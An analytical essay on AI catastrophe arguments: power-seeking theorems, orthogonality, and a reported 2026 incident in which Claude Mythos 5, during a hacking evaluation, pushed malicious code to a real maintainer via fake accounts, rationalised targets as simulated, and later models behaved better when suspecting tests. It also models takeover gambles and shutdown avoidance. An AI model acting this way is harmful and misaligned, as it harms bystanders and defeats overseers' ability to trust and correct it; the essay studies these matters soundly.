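Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, came closest to addressing whether an AI would consume people. They asked when an agent would leave alone a part of the universe it doesn't care about. In their model, the universe is divided into separate regions. At each step, the agent chooses an action in every region and divides its resources among the regions. Some actions use up resources and others produce more. The agent scores each region by its final state and follows the strategy with the highest total score. It is indifferent to a region if it gives every possible state of that region the same score.

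Suppose an AI wants telescopes on the Moon and is indifferent to an island where people live. Covering the island with solar panels would use some energy at first but soon produce more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan that returns more resources than it uses a "cheap lunch". They prove that if the extra energy would let the AI achieve more on the Moon than it otherwise could, every best strategy takes something from the island. If the AI has no use for the extra energy, taking it is only one of several equally good strategies.

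An AI that cares a little about the island may still take its resources. Suppose the AI would score 100 on the Moon without the island's energy and 130 with it, and the island's best and worst states differ by only 20 points. Every best strategy still takes resources from the island, because the AI gains 30 points by doing so and can lose at most 20 there. If the gain were only 10, the theorem would not apply, and the AI might leave the island alone.

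Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that a result of this kind is about trade-offs and adds little to what people already knew about them. Hardly anyone doubts that an agent will sacrifice something it values less for something it values more. The theorem takes the agent's values as given, so it can't show that an AI would value people little enough to sacrifice them. He is right, but the theorem does support Soares's reply to those who think an indifferent AI would ignore humanity because resources are plentiful elsewhere.

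The theorem also proves less than it may seem to, because "taking something" could mean putting panels on an empty hillside, which would have little effect on the islanders. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy world made of bits to show how an agent might strip a region completely. Each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means burnt. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain a unit of energy, and can use a unit to change a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Its score is the number of 1s, with some regions counting for more than others.

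Suppose people live in a region whose four bits read 0110, and they want them to stay that way. If the agent is indifferent to the region, and there are at least four 0s to change elsewhere, it burns three or all four of the bits. If it cares about the region, it wants 1s there. It might burn one 0 and use the energy to change the other, which leaves X111, where X is the burned bit. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that the people do not get what they want in either case. But in the second case, this is because the agent cares about the number of 1s in the region and not about what the people want. An agent that scored 0110 highest would leave the bits as they were.

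The model has other limits, several of them acknowledged in the paper. The agent always finds the best strategy, which no real system could do. It stands outside the world it acts on, so the model can represent its death only crudely. Other agents are included only as predictable parts of that world, so the model offers little insight into rivals of similar strength. In the online discussion *I was surprised that the instrumental convergence hypothesis had been proven*, one participant wanted to know how much changing the toy model would change the result, but expected instrumental convergence to appear in many such models.

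### Power as the ability to achieve many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied what agents with very different goals would tend to do in the same environment. They used Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model for reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns from rewards. Each process has a fixed set of states, and each state has a reward. In each state the agent chooses an action, which determines either the next state or the odds of each possible next state. A reward one step away counts γ times as much as a reward now, where γ is between 0 and 1. A patient agent has a γ close to 1.

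They measure the power of a state by how well an ideal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [best achievable total from s − reward at s]

The definition subtracts the reward at s because the agent is already there and can't affect it. The fraction at the front converts a total into an average per step. If every state had a reward of 1, every state would have a power of 1.

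A robot stands at a junction with two doors. One leads to a cupboard where it shuts down for good. The other leads to a hall with four rooms, where it must choose one and stay for ever. The robot is so patient that only the state it ends up in matters. If each of the five end states has a random reward between 0 and 1, the cupboard has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the hall has a power of 4/5, the average of the best of four draws. The cupboard has the highest reward one time in five, so the robot goes into the hall four times in five.

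The same fraction holds for any five different rewards, such as 10, 7, 5, 2 and 0. There are 120 ways to assign these numbers to the five end states. In 24 of them the cupboard gets the 10, so the robot shuts down. In the other 96 it goes into the hall.

Turner and colleagues call each reassignment of the same rewards a permutation, which amounts to relabelling the states. They compare two options by checking whether one contains a copy of the other after swapping some labels. The hall contains a copy of the cupboard because each of its rooms is also a place where the robot stays for ever. They prove that in such cases, for any starting reward function, at least as many relabellings favour the larger option as favour the smaller one. States with more options also have at least as much power under most relabellings.

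Patient agents tend to avoid shutdown in many environments because being switched off usually leads to one final state, while staying on leads to many. In Pac-Man, for example, being caught by the nearest ghost leads to a "game over" screen, but a player who escapes can still reach thousands of endings. Most reward functions therefore favour escaping, although few of them are related to the game's usual score.

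An agent sometimes chooses the state with less power. In one example, going north gives access to three final destinations, while going north-east gives access to only two of those three. North has more power (3/4 against 2/3). But when rewards are random, the agent goes north-east two times in three, because the destination with the highest reward is usually one of those two and going north would be a detour.

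Keeping options open can also mean leaving things alone. A robot that smashed a vase as soon as it entered a room would lose every future in which the vase was intact, so Turner and colleagues suggest that most reward functions favour not smashing it straight away. Killing everyone is at least as irreversible, and an AI that took control but left people alive would keep more options than one that killed them. The theorem therefore gives more support to the prediction that people would lose control than to the prediction that they would die.

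Turner and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that very patient agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents. They say their results don't prove that a superintelligence would seek power. The theorems are about agents that act perfectly and can see the whole state of a finite world. The theorems also give equal weight to every relabelling of a reward function, whereas designers try to choose a good one.

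### From ideal agents to trained ones

Two later papers deal with some of these limits. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the agent doesn't have to act perfectly, as long as it is "retargetable", meaning that changing its goal or settings can redirect it from one outcome to another. If a set of rewards sends the robot to the cupboard, swapping the cupboard's reward with any one of the four rooms' rewards sends it to that room instead. So for each set of rewards that leads to shutdown, there are four that don't. The paper proves that this counting argument works for many ways of making decisions, even choosing an ending at random. It fails for a robot that always walks into the cupboard whatever its rewards are.

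Turner and Tadepalli argue that better training methods make agents more retargetable. Their example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and treasure. An older learning algorithm, DQN, never learned to leave the first room, so changing the value of the treasures elsewhere would not change what it did. An algorithm that explores well can learn to fetch whichever treasure is worth most. Developers want AI systems they can direct to many different tasks, and Turner and Tadepalli speculate that this flexibility would make advanced systems tend to seek power. They also list cases in which their results would not be alarming, such as an AI that shares human interests.

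*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) examines what happens after training has ruled out some goals. Its example is CoinRun, a game in which researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin at the end of each level. The goals "get the coin" and "get to the end" both fitted everything the agent saw in training. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

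Suppose a trained agent faces an unfamiliar situation where it can shut down or carry on. Training never tested how much it values the states it can reach from there, so swapping those values would not change its behavior in training. Krakovna and Kramar assume that shutting down brings a reward only once, while the agent can return to some other states repeatedly. If the agent is patient enough and can reach n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals compatible with its training lead it to avoid shutdown, which is at least four in five when n is 4.

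This improves on counting every possible goal, but it depends on two strong assumptions. The agent must be equally likely to have learned any of the compatible goals, and none of the states it could reach from the new situation can have appeared in training. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that these assumptions put no constraint on the learned goal apart from good performance in the states the agent visited. Real training probably constrains the goal more than that. If an AI has shut down on request in a thousand offices, it will probably do so in the next one too, even though a goal that made an exception for that office would fit its training equally well. CoinRun shows that training can leave an agent with the wrong goal, but the goal it learned, "get to the end", is still closely related to what the researchers wanted.

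### Power as a wider choice of lotteries

Tarsney wanted a result that assumed less about an agent's goals and surroundings. He imagines an agent moving through a finite tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, which assigns a probability to each possible outcome. An agent has more power when it can choose from a larger set of lotteries.

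He then considers an expected-utility maximiser whose goals are unknown. He assumes that every outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, that no utility function is ruled out in advance, and that the agent prefers some outcomes to others. He doesn't assume, as Gallow does, that the scores of different outcomes are independent, but his model also leaves out the pattern that makes 9,999 chess wins almost as good as 10,000.

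Tarsney proves four results about an agent choosing between a stronger position and a weaker one:

| What the stronger position offers | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the weaker one offers, and more | It is more likely to choose the stronger position |
| More than the weaker one in every direction | It is practically certain to choose the stronger position |
| A relabelled copy of the weaker one's lotteries, and more | It is at least as likely to choose the stronger position |
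| More than a relabelled copy in every direction | It is more likely to choose the stronger position, but not certain to |

Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In the weaker position, each has a 1/3 chance whatever the agent does. In the stronger position, the agent can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves 1/4 for each of the others. The agent will do better in the stronger position unless it values all three outcomes equally. If it could raise the chance of only the first outcome, an agent that disliked that outcome would gain nothing, so the extra choice would attract only some agents.

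The third result is weaker because extra options sometimes appeal only to agents that would have chosen the same path without them. In Tarsney's example, the first path gives outcomes A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The second lets the agent choose between two lotteries, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. An agent that prefers A to B takes the first path and one that prefers B to A takes the second, so the odds are even although the second path has more options.

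These results support several of the goals on Bostrom's list. A dead agent has only one lottery available. If the agent could get that same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing, survival never reduces its choice. Free information never reduces its choice either, because the agent can ignore it. Tarsney thinks that money, energy and computing power can widen an agent's choice in every direction, but he admits that this involves a good deal of idealisation. In real life, gaining one option usually means giving up another.

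### Why power can't always be ranked

When one position is better for some purposes and worse for others, an agent's choice may depend on what it wants. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions can predict what agents will tend to choose without more information about their goals. With four possible outcomes, for example, one agent might be satisfied with three of them and another with only one. Both agents value satisfactory outcomes at 1 and the rest at 0.

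| Position | Easy-to-please agent | Hard-to-please agent |
|---|---|---|
| No control (each outcome has a 1/4 chance) | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Veto (remove one outcome, and the others have 1/3 each) | 1 | 1/3 |
| Boost (raise one outcome to 1/2, and the others have 1/6 each) | 5/6 | 1/2 |
| Absolute power (choose any outcome) | 1 | 1 |

The easy-to-please agent prefers the veto because it can remove the only outcome it dislikes, whereas the boost would leave a one-in-six chance of that outcome. The hard-to-please agent prefers the boost because the veto gives it only a one-in-three chance of what it wants. Neither option is more powerful for every agent, so an observer who didn't know which kind of agent was choosing could not predict the choice from power alone.

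An agent's choice is easier to predict when absolute power is an option, because absolute power includes every possible lottery, so no agent can do better with anything else. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. If an agent could pick any outcome and get it with 97% probability, with a 1% chance of each of the others, this would be worth 0.99 to the easy-to-please agent and 0.97 to the other. Both would much prefer it to having no control.

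However, the two agents would not take the same risks to gain absolute power. Suppose a failed attempt to gain it is worth nothing to either agent. If they start with no control, the hard-to-please agent will try when its chance of success is above 25%, and the easy-to-please agent when its chance is above 75%. Once the easy-to-please agent has the veto, it has nothing to gain by trying.

Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting the behaviour of AIs that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It may tell us little about AIs in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and nobody can expect to control everything. An AI might also dislike seizing power, regardless of what it would gain. But he notes that someone who knew nothing about the AI's goals would have no more reason to expect this dislike than a love of power.

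### Thorstad's objections

One of Thorstad's three main objections to the theorems of Turner and colleagues is that they prove the wrong thing, because resisting shutdown is different from seeking so much power that humanity permanently loses control. An AI that wanted to save whales would have reason to stay switched on, and it would have more power in Turner's sense if it were better placed to save them. Turner and colleagues offer little argument for the step from avoiding shutdown to taking resources from others.

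This correctly describes what they proved. Omohundro suggested one way to fill the gap: an owner who keeps trying to switch off the chess robot gives it a reason to stop him permanently. But whether it would do so depends on what it would lose by harming him and whether it could win, and the theorems don't cover either. Benson-Tilsen and Soares did prove a theorem about taking resources, but it applies only when the agent cares little enough about the region it takes them from.

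In another objection, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. Suppose the cupboard in the earlier example becomes a Dreamland with 20 states, and the robot could stay in any of them for ever. Now 20 of the 24 end states are in Dreamland, so by the same counting the robot would go there five times in six.

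If Turner and colleagues accept this, people could make AI safe by offering every AI a large enough Dreamland. If they reply that an intelligent agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, they can no longer count states to show that it would avoid shutdown, because the four rooms off the hall might be much the same to it too. This objection is strong because the figure of four in five came from treating the cupboard and each room as separate outcomes of equal standing. Someone who counted the four rooms as one outcome, "carrying on", would get even odds.

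Dreamland is a weaker objection to the first two of Tarsney's results, which don't involve relabelling. An agent that stays outside Dreamland but can enter whenever it likes has every lottery that Dreamland offers, plus others. The objection also has little force when an agent has particular goals in the outside world. A paperclip maximiser can't make paperclips in Dreamland, so the number of options there would not matter to it.

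Thorstad's third objection is that we learn little about a real agent by relabelling its goals. An AI that wants to shut down acts on that goal, even if most relabellings of its goals would make it want to stay on. The relabelled goals matter only if the AI could easily have ended up with one of them. He compares this to his own preference for helping an old lady over robbing her, which could not easily have been reversed.

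Two of the earlier papers partly answer this objection. Turner and Tadepalli examine how changing the training rewards changes an agent's behaviour, and Krakovna and Kramar count only goals that fit the training data. Both approaches are better than relabelling goals on paper, but neither shows how likely a real training process is to produce each goal. The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who treats four in five as a forecast, though it doesn't show that the true figure is low. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) starts with an agent that doesn't resist shutdown and examines how fragile that behaviour is. For a particular AI, this is more useful to know than how many relabellings of its goals would make it resist.

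### When one agent's power costs another's

None of these theorems shows that an agent with more power must leave others with less. In Tarsney's example, a group of friends ordering a pizza all want mushrooms and green peppers, but if any one of them suggested other toppings, the rest would agree. Each friend could therefore get any pizza, so by Tarsney's definition they all have absolute power over the order at the same time.

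This arrangement fails once two friends want different toppings and neither will give way. If one can be sure of getting anchovies, the other can't be sure of preventing it. Tarsney thinks power is then at least partly rivalrous, meaning that one agent can have more only if another has less. He leaves open exactly when seeking power would require disempowering others. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand this either.

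People would limit an AI's power for as long as they could switch it off or build a rival. The AI could remove that limit by killing them or by confiscating their computer chips. Tarsney's definition of power gives no reason to prefer either method.

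## Whether understanding human ends brings care for them

The theorems take an AI's goals as given. If any mind clever enough to overpower humanity would also see that people matter, and act accordingly, there would be little reason to worry that it could use their atoms. According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence doesn't guarantee this, so an AI could understand people perfectly and still want only to make paperclips.

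### Skill at finding means

Bostrom's 2012 argument for the thesis relied on his narrow sense of intelligence as skill at finding means to ends. That skill needs a goal but doesn't supply one. A chess program, for example, searches for moves that lead to high-scoring positions. If a programmer reversed the scores, the same search would look for moves that lose the game, and a faster computer would make it better at finding them.

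Bostrom also borrowed a human example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains as everyone does, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would rather be in agony next Tuesday than have a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom didn't need to decide whether it was, because the man could still be a brilliant planner who, for example, scheduled all his dental work for Tuesdays.

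The argument comes from David Hume's view that beliefs move people to act only when combined with a desire. If Hume was right, learning facts about people could never by itself make an AI care about them. Bostrom argued that orthogonality could hold even if Hume was wrong. Even if some beliefs do motivate on their own, an AI might have a stronger desire that always outweighed them. It might also become extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs, or have a mind so alien that it contained nothing we would call a belief or a desire.

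### Whether the argument uses two kinds of intelligence

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) that the usual argument for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two different senses. Its first premise is that AI could become so intelligent that people lose control of it. They think this requires general intelligence, the kind humans have, which includes thinking about which goals are worth pursuing. The second premise is the orthogonality thesis, which they think is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which takes goals as given. They argue that the conclusion follows only if both premises use the same sense of the word, in which case at least one premise is false. Müller and Cannon accept that a purely instrumental AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

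The objection draws on people's ability to question why they pursue their goals. For example, a woman who trained as a lawyer to please her father may realise at thirty that this was a poor reason. A machine that could outwit every government but could never consider whether paperclips were worth making would have a strange gap in its abilities.

One reply is that an AI needs skill in engineering, strategy and persuasion to take control, not wisdom, and these skills are all ways of finding means to an end. To predict how a general will react, it has to know what he values, but it doesn't have to share his values. So the first premise may need only instrumental intelligence broad enough to cover everything people do to stay in charge.

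Müller and Cannon could answer that nobody has built such a system, and that a mind so broad might be unable to avoid reflecting on its goals. But reflecting on a goal requires a standard to judge it by. If the paperclip maximiser judged its goal by how many paperclips would result, it would approve of the goal and keep pursuing it. Reflection would lead it to care about people only if it accepted some standard other than its present desires, and their objection doesn't show that it would.

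### Whether seeing what matters would move a machine

Moral realists hold that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks about them. Some realists add that a good enough reasoner would discover these truths, much as it would discover mathematical truths, and that understanding them would move it to act. This view has some historical support, since moral arguments helped turn people against slavery, including a few who had profited from it. A superintelligence could consider every argument that philosophers have made, and probably many better ones.

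This view claims both that reason can find moral truths and that finding them is enough to change what anyone does. A person could accept the first claim and deny the second. Plenty of people are convinced that eating meat is wrong and go on eating it. A defender might reply that these people don't really believe it, or that they feel some reluctance but have a stronger desire for meat. The second reply concedes that other desires can outweigh moral motives, so a superintelligence might also feel some reluctance to harm humans but have a stronger desire to make paperclips. The view is reassuring only if moral truths produce a motive that outweighs all others in every sufficiently intelligent mind. Human examples can't establish that, because humans evolved to care about each other before they did any philosophy.

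Bostrom gave a different reply. Even if a fully rational agent would grasp the moral truth and act on it, a superintelligence might not be fully rational in that sense. It might lack the faculty needed to grasp moral truth and still be highly capable in other ways, just as a colour-blind engineer can design an excellent traffic light.

Moral truth might also be less favourable to people than they hope. If traditional utilitarianism were correct, an AI that recognised this and acted on it would have reason to replace humanity with happier digital minds. An AI that acted on moral truth would be safe for us only if our survival had enough moral weight.

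Moral realism may be true, and none of these replies refutes it. But the replies leave open several ways a superintelligence could be harmful even if moral realism is true, so developers would be unwise to rely on it for safety.

### Agents that take instructions in ordinary language

Orthogonality is a claim about possible minds, while AI companies build particular ones and train them on an enormous amount of human writing. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that this matters for the safety of language agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and act, with goals people can state in ordinary words. As Thorstad reports their argument, language models show consistently high moral understanding, so they are much less likely to exploit a badly worded goal.

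Older systems did not receive instructions in words. In one experiment, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it according to the height of the red brick. It learned to stand the red brick on end instead. The reward was its only guide to what the researchers wanted, whereas a language agent told to "put the red brick on the blue one" would know what stacking was.

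GPT-4o showed this kind of understanding when Thorstad asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, as the machine in Russell's example does. It refused and wrote that "my goal would be to eradicate suffering and save lives efficiently". Thorstad had given it the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible and had not mentioned suffering or saving lives. The model added these aims, which a person giving such an instruction would probably have had in mind.

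Thorstad also asked GPT-4o about the agent that learned to collect keys and ignore the chests they opened. GPT-4o rejected that strategy because the game gave points for chests, not keys. Thorstad expects such mistakes to become rarer as systems meet a wider range of situations.

He is probably right about misunderstandings. It is now hard to imagine a superintelligence giving everyone tumours because it thought the doctors wanted that. But the AI that Yudkowsky and Soares fear could understand the doctors perfectly well without caring what they want. A con man who telephones lonely widowers may understand loneliness better than the widowers' children do, and he uses that understanding to get their savings.

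GPT-4o understood the request and also rejected the harmful plan. But it had no patients, laboratory or unfinished work, so it gave up nothing by refusing, and Thorstad's question drew its attention to the harm. Its answer therefore reveals little about what it would do if a harmful plan helped it complete a task. A more informative test would give a model a difficult task and make a harmful shortcut available without pointing it out.

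### Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, ran such a test by accident in July 2026. It was measuring the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in an exercise that required the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a small network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and it ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

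Constantin's *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (2026) reports that a mistake in the instructions had prohibited the intended solution, making the exercise very difficult or even impossible to solve within the rules. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project, then created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes, and AISI found no real-world harm.

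During the attack, Mythos 5 described its targets as simulated characters in the exercise. If it had believed this, it would have been mistaken, and better information should have stopped it. AISI investigated that possibility in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), published in October with a technical paper.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise, and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the outside world so that nobody could be harmed. Separately, they asked it directly about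 the maintainer and the limits of its task.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when it resumed work, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added an explicit instruction not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

The explicit prohibition thus stopped most of the attacks, while the facts about the maintainer had stopped none. Perhaps Mythos 5 gives much more weight to the limits of its task than to harm done to a stranger. The prohibition may also have worked partly as a reminder. Järviniemi and colleagues read the models' written reasoning and found explicit discussion of harm in between 11% and 57% of the runs in which a model attacked, depending on the model. A driver who is late for work may speed past a school without thinking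 of the children, though he would say it was dangerous if his passenger asked. He cares about children, but his concern doesn't affect his driving that morning.

The gap appeared in six of the seven models that the researchers compared in this way, including models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. These six often attacked in circumstances where they stated, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The result depended somewhat on the question, however. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

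### Mistakes that favour the task

Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and the model often inferred from this that the maintainer must be an AI. Human programmers use such assistants too, so the file was no evidence either way.

Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid justification and counted them in the models' answers. Every one they found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Anthropic models did. If the cause were ordinary incompetence, some mistakes would probably have supported the opposite view, and the more capable model would probably have made fewer. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and think the likely motive was to complete the task, although they had only indirect evidence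 of how training might have caused it.

Constantin quotes Anthropic's description of the episode as "a serious failure of alignment". Anthropic separately reviewed other incidents in which its models had gained access to real systems. It found biased reasoning about whether the internet was real, and recklessness, which it defined as a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

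These findings are limited because they concern hacking exercises, where the goal is to attack things, and because the models' written reasoning may not reveal what caused their behaviour. The replays were also simulated, so a model that said so was correct, although the original maintainer was certainly real. Järviniemi and colleagues think the simulation doesn't undermine their main findings about Mythos 5.

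### Lower rates in newer models

The same researchers built a larger test with 100 simulated scenarios in which a model working on a hacking exercise could attack someone outside the exercise. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to that person. When a model stopped short of this, they looked for the main reason in its written reasoning.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping short |
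|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to be too difficult. A more skilful model with the same inclinations might have gone further. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that greater skill partly explains why attack rates rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, and from GPT-5.5 to its two successors. The rise at OpenAI also shows that newer models do not always behave better. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes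 the same increase, which AISI found in testing before the model's public release. In the larger test, though, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its results were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet.

Anthropic's newer model, Mythos 5.1, attempted a delivery at a rate of 0.3%, about one two-hundredth as often as Mythos 5. Anthropic found a much smaller fall in its own test. eWeek reports that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, compared with roughly 80% for an earlier Mythos model. In replays of the original incident, Mythos 5.1 still often attacked while stating that this would harm real people, so the 0.3% rate cannot be a general measure of its conduct.

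The newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently when it doesn't, and the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from such suspicion. As a model's understanding grows, it also gets better at recognising tests, which makes its good behaviour in them less informative.

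### What greater competence would correct

A more competent AI would make fewer factual errors, such as giving a patient the wrong drug after misreading a chart. It would also misinterpret instructions less often, because it would know that people who ask for a cure for cancer want to be alive and well afterwards, and that standing a red brick on end doesn't count as stacking it.

Neither improvement would correct an error of aim, in which the AI knows what people want but puts something else first. The passer-by who injured a motorcyclist by dragging him off the road needed first-aid training, but the burglar would not become honest by learning more about locks or the families he robs. Competence could even make an error of aim more harmful, since an AI that only practical obstacles can stop will meet fewer of them as it improves.

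An aim can also cause errors of fact, so the distinction between the two is less clear. Mythos 5 had evidence that the maintainer was real and could draw the right conclusion when asked. But while working, it tended to find reasons for the conclusion that let it continue. A more capable model with the same bias might find better reasons, which a human supervisor would find harder to see through.

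Understanding is still valuable to developers. Present models can usually recognise harm and explain why it is wrong, so developers no longer have to define it from scratch. But they have to make that knowledge govern what a model does when nobody has asked about harm, such as on the fortieth step of a frustrating task. The lower attack rates in Anthropic's newer models would be strong evidence of progress if they also held in runs where the models did not suspect a test.

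## Which goals stop short of taking everything

An AI that puts something else ahead of people would be far less dangerous if a small amount of resources could satisfy it. Some human wants can be satisfied this way. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* that a diver whose air supply fails will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough oxygen don't stockpile it. Wants such as wealth are harder to satisfy, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to have at least one want that it can never fully satisfy.

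### Linear, logarithmic and bounded value

Suppose an AI could eventually control 10²⁰ stars. The value it places on having R of them is linear if each star adds as much as the one before. The value is logarithmic if, once the AI has many stars, each doubling of R adds the same amount. It is bounded if it has a ceiling, which the AI may approach without ever reaching. It is capped if it reaches that ceiling, after which more stars add nothing.

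The last column shows what the AI loses by giving up 100 billion stars, or about one galaxy, which is a billionth of its final total.

| Shape | Value of R stars | First star | All 10²⁰ stars | Loss from giving up a billionth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | R | 1 | 10²⁰ | 10¹¹ |
| Logarithmic | ln(1 + R) | 0.69 | 46 | 10⁻⁹ |
| Bounded | R/(R + 1) | 0.5 | almost 1 | 10⁻²⁹ |
| Capped at one star | R up to 1, then 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

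The linear AI would accept that loss for people's sake only if it valued them more than 100 billion times as much as its first star. The logarithmic AI would have to value them only about one 700-millionth as much as its first star, and the bounded AI far less than that. Greenblatt thinks sparing humanity would take less than a billionth of an AI's resources, so very slight care could be enough for the logarithmic or the bounded AI.

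An indifferent AI with an uncapped goal would not give up even 10⁻²⁹ of the available resources to spare people. If its goal were capped, it would lose nothing by sparing them, but it would also have no reason to protect them from the by-products of its work.

### Why Earth is worth most at the start

An AI with diminishing returns wants Earth most when it has little else. Just after taking control, it has no other stars, and nearly everything it can use is on Earth. Suppose R now counts Earths instead of stars, and the AI has two, our planet and an equal amount of material in space. Leaving Earth alone would lower the logarithmic AI's utility by 0.41 and the bounded AI's by 0.17. With a million Earths, they would lose only 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹². The linear AI would lose 1 in both cases.

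A patient AI would look at the final total instead. If its industry doubled every month, giving up half its resources at the start would set it back one month. By Ord's figures, that delay would lose it about one part in 60 billion of the reachable universe. But Yudkowsky and Soares point out that even an AI content with a few solar systems would have to start from Earth. The simplest way to reach the others would be to extract Earth's resources, and an indifferent AI might not bother to look for another way.

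### Gambling for everything

The shape of an AI's goal also affects the risks it will take. Suppose it can either have one star for certain or gamble, getting all 10²⁰ stars if it wins and none if it loses. If the chance of winning is one in a billion, the gamble is worth 100 billion stars on average, so the linear AI takes it. The bounded AI values all the stars only twice as much as one star, so it takes the certain star unless the chance of winning is above one half.

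| Shape | Gives up a sure star when the chance of everything exceeds | Sure payment worth as much as an even chance of everything |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 in 10²⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁹ stars |
| Logarithmic | 1.5% | 10 billion stars |
| Bounded | 50% | 1 star |
| Capped at one star | Never | Half a star |

An attempted takeover is a gamble of this kind. Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) that developers should train AIs to have quickly diminishing returns, so that people could afford to pay a misaligned one not to rebel. They recommend a bounded function of the AI's wealth w in dollars:

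u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

A larger α makes the AI more cautious. With α = 0.01, it prefers a certain $40 to a 50% chance of $100. It values $1,000 at 0.99995 and the whole universe at 1, so it has almost nothing to gain beyond $1,000.

Suppose this AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and would leave it with nothing if it failed. People offer it x dollars to cooperate, but it thinks there is only a 51% chance that they will pay. It cooperates when:

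0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.50

A payment of about $394 is enough, which Thornley and MacAskill convert into a wage of about 10 cents a day. If the AI were 99% sure of being paid, about $70 would be enough. With an α of one millionth, the AI would be nearly risk-neutral about bets of $1,000, and the required payment would rise to $3.94 million, or around $1,000 a day. They think a day of superintelligent work would be worth much more than $1,000.

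Diminishing returns are not always enough for such a deal. With the same 51% trust, the logarithmic AI would demand about 40% of the 10²⁰ stars, because its value has no upper limit. An AI with the bounded function would accept less, but only if it thought payment was more likely than victory. If it were 99% sure of winning and 95% sure of being paid, it would rebel even if people offered it everything. Thornley and MacAskill accept this, and hope to pay earlier, weaker AIs to reveal their misalignment and help align the stronger ones. Their proposal is therefore useful mainly before anyone builds an overwhelmingly powerful AI.

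An AI can also be too cautious. If α were 1, the AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than take a 51% chance of $394. Thornley and MacAskill warn against combining their function with the sole aim of maximising human welfare, because the resulting AI might drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny risk of a worse fate.

In an online discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, a reader suggested that bold AIs might be preferable because they would attempt hopeless takeovers and reveal the danger. A defender of the proposal replied that deals with risk-averse AIs could provide safety research as well as evidence, without the risk of a takeover attempt succeeding. The reply is convincing about the research, but people might find a paid confession less persuasive than an AI caught attempting a takeover.

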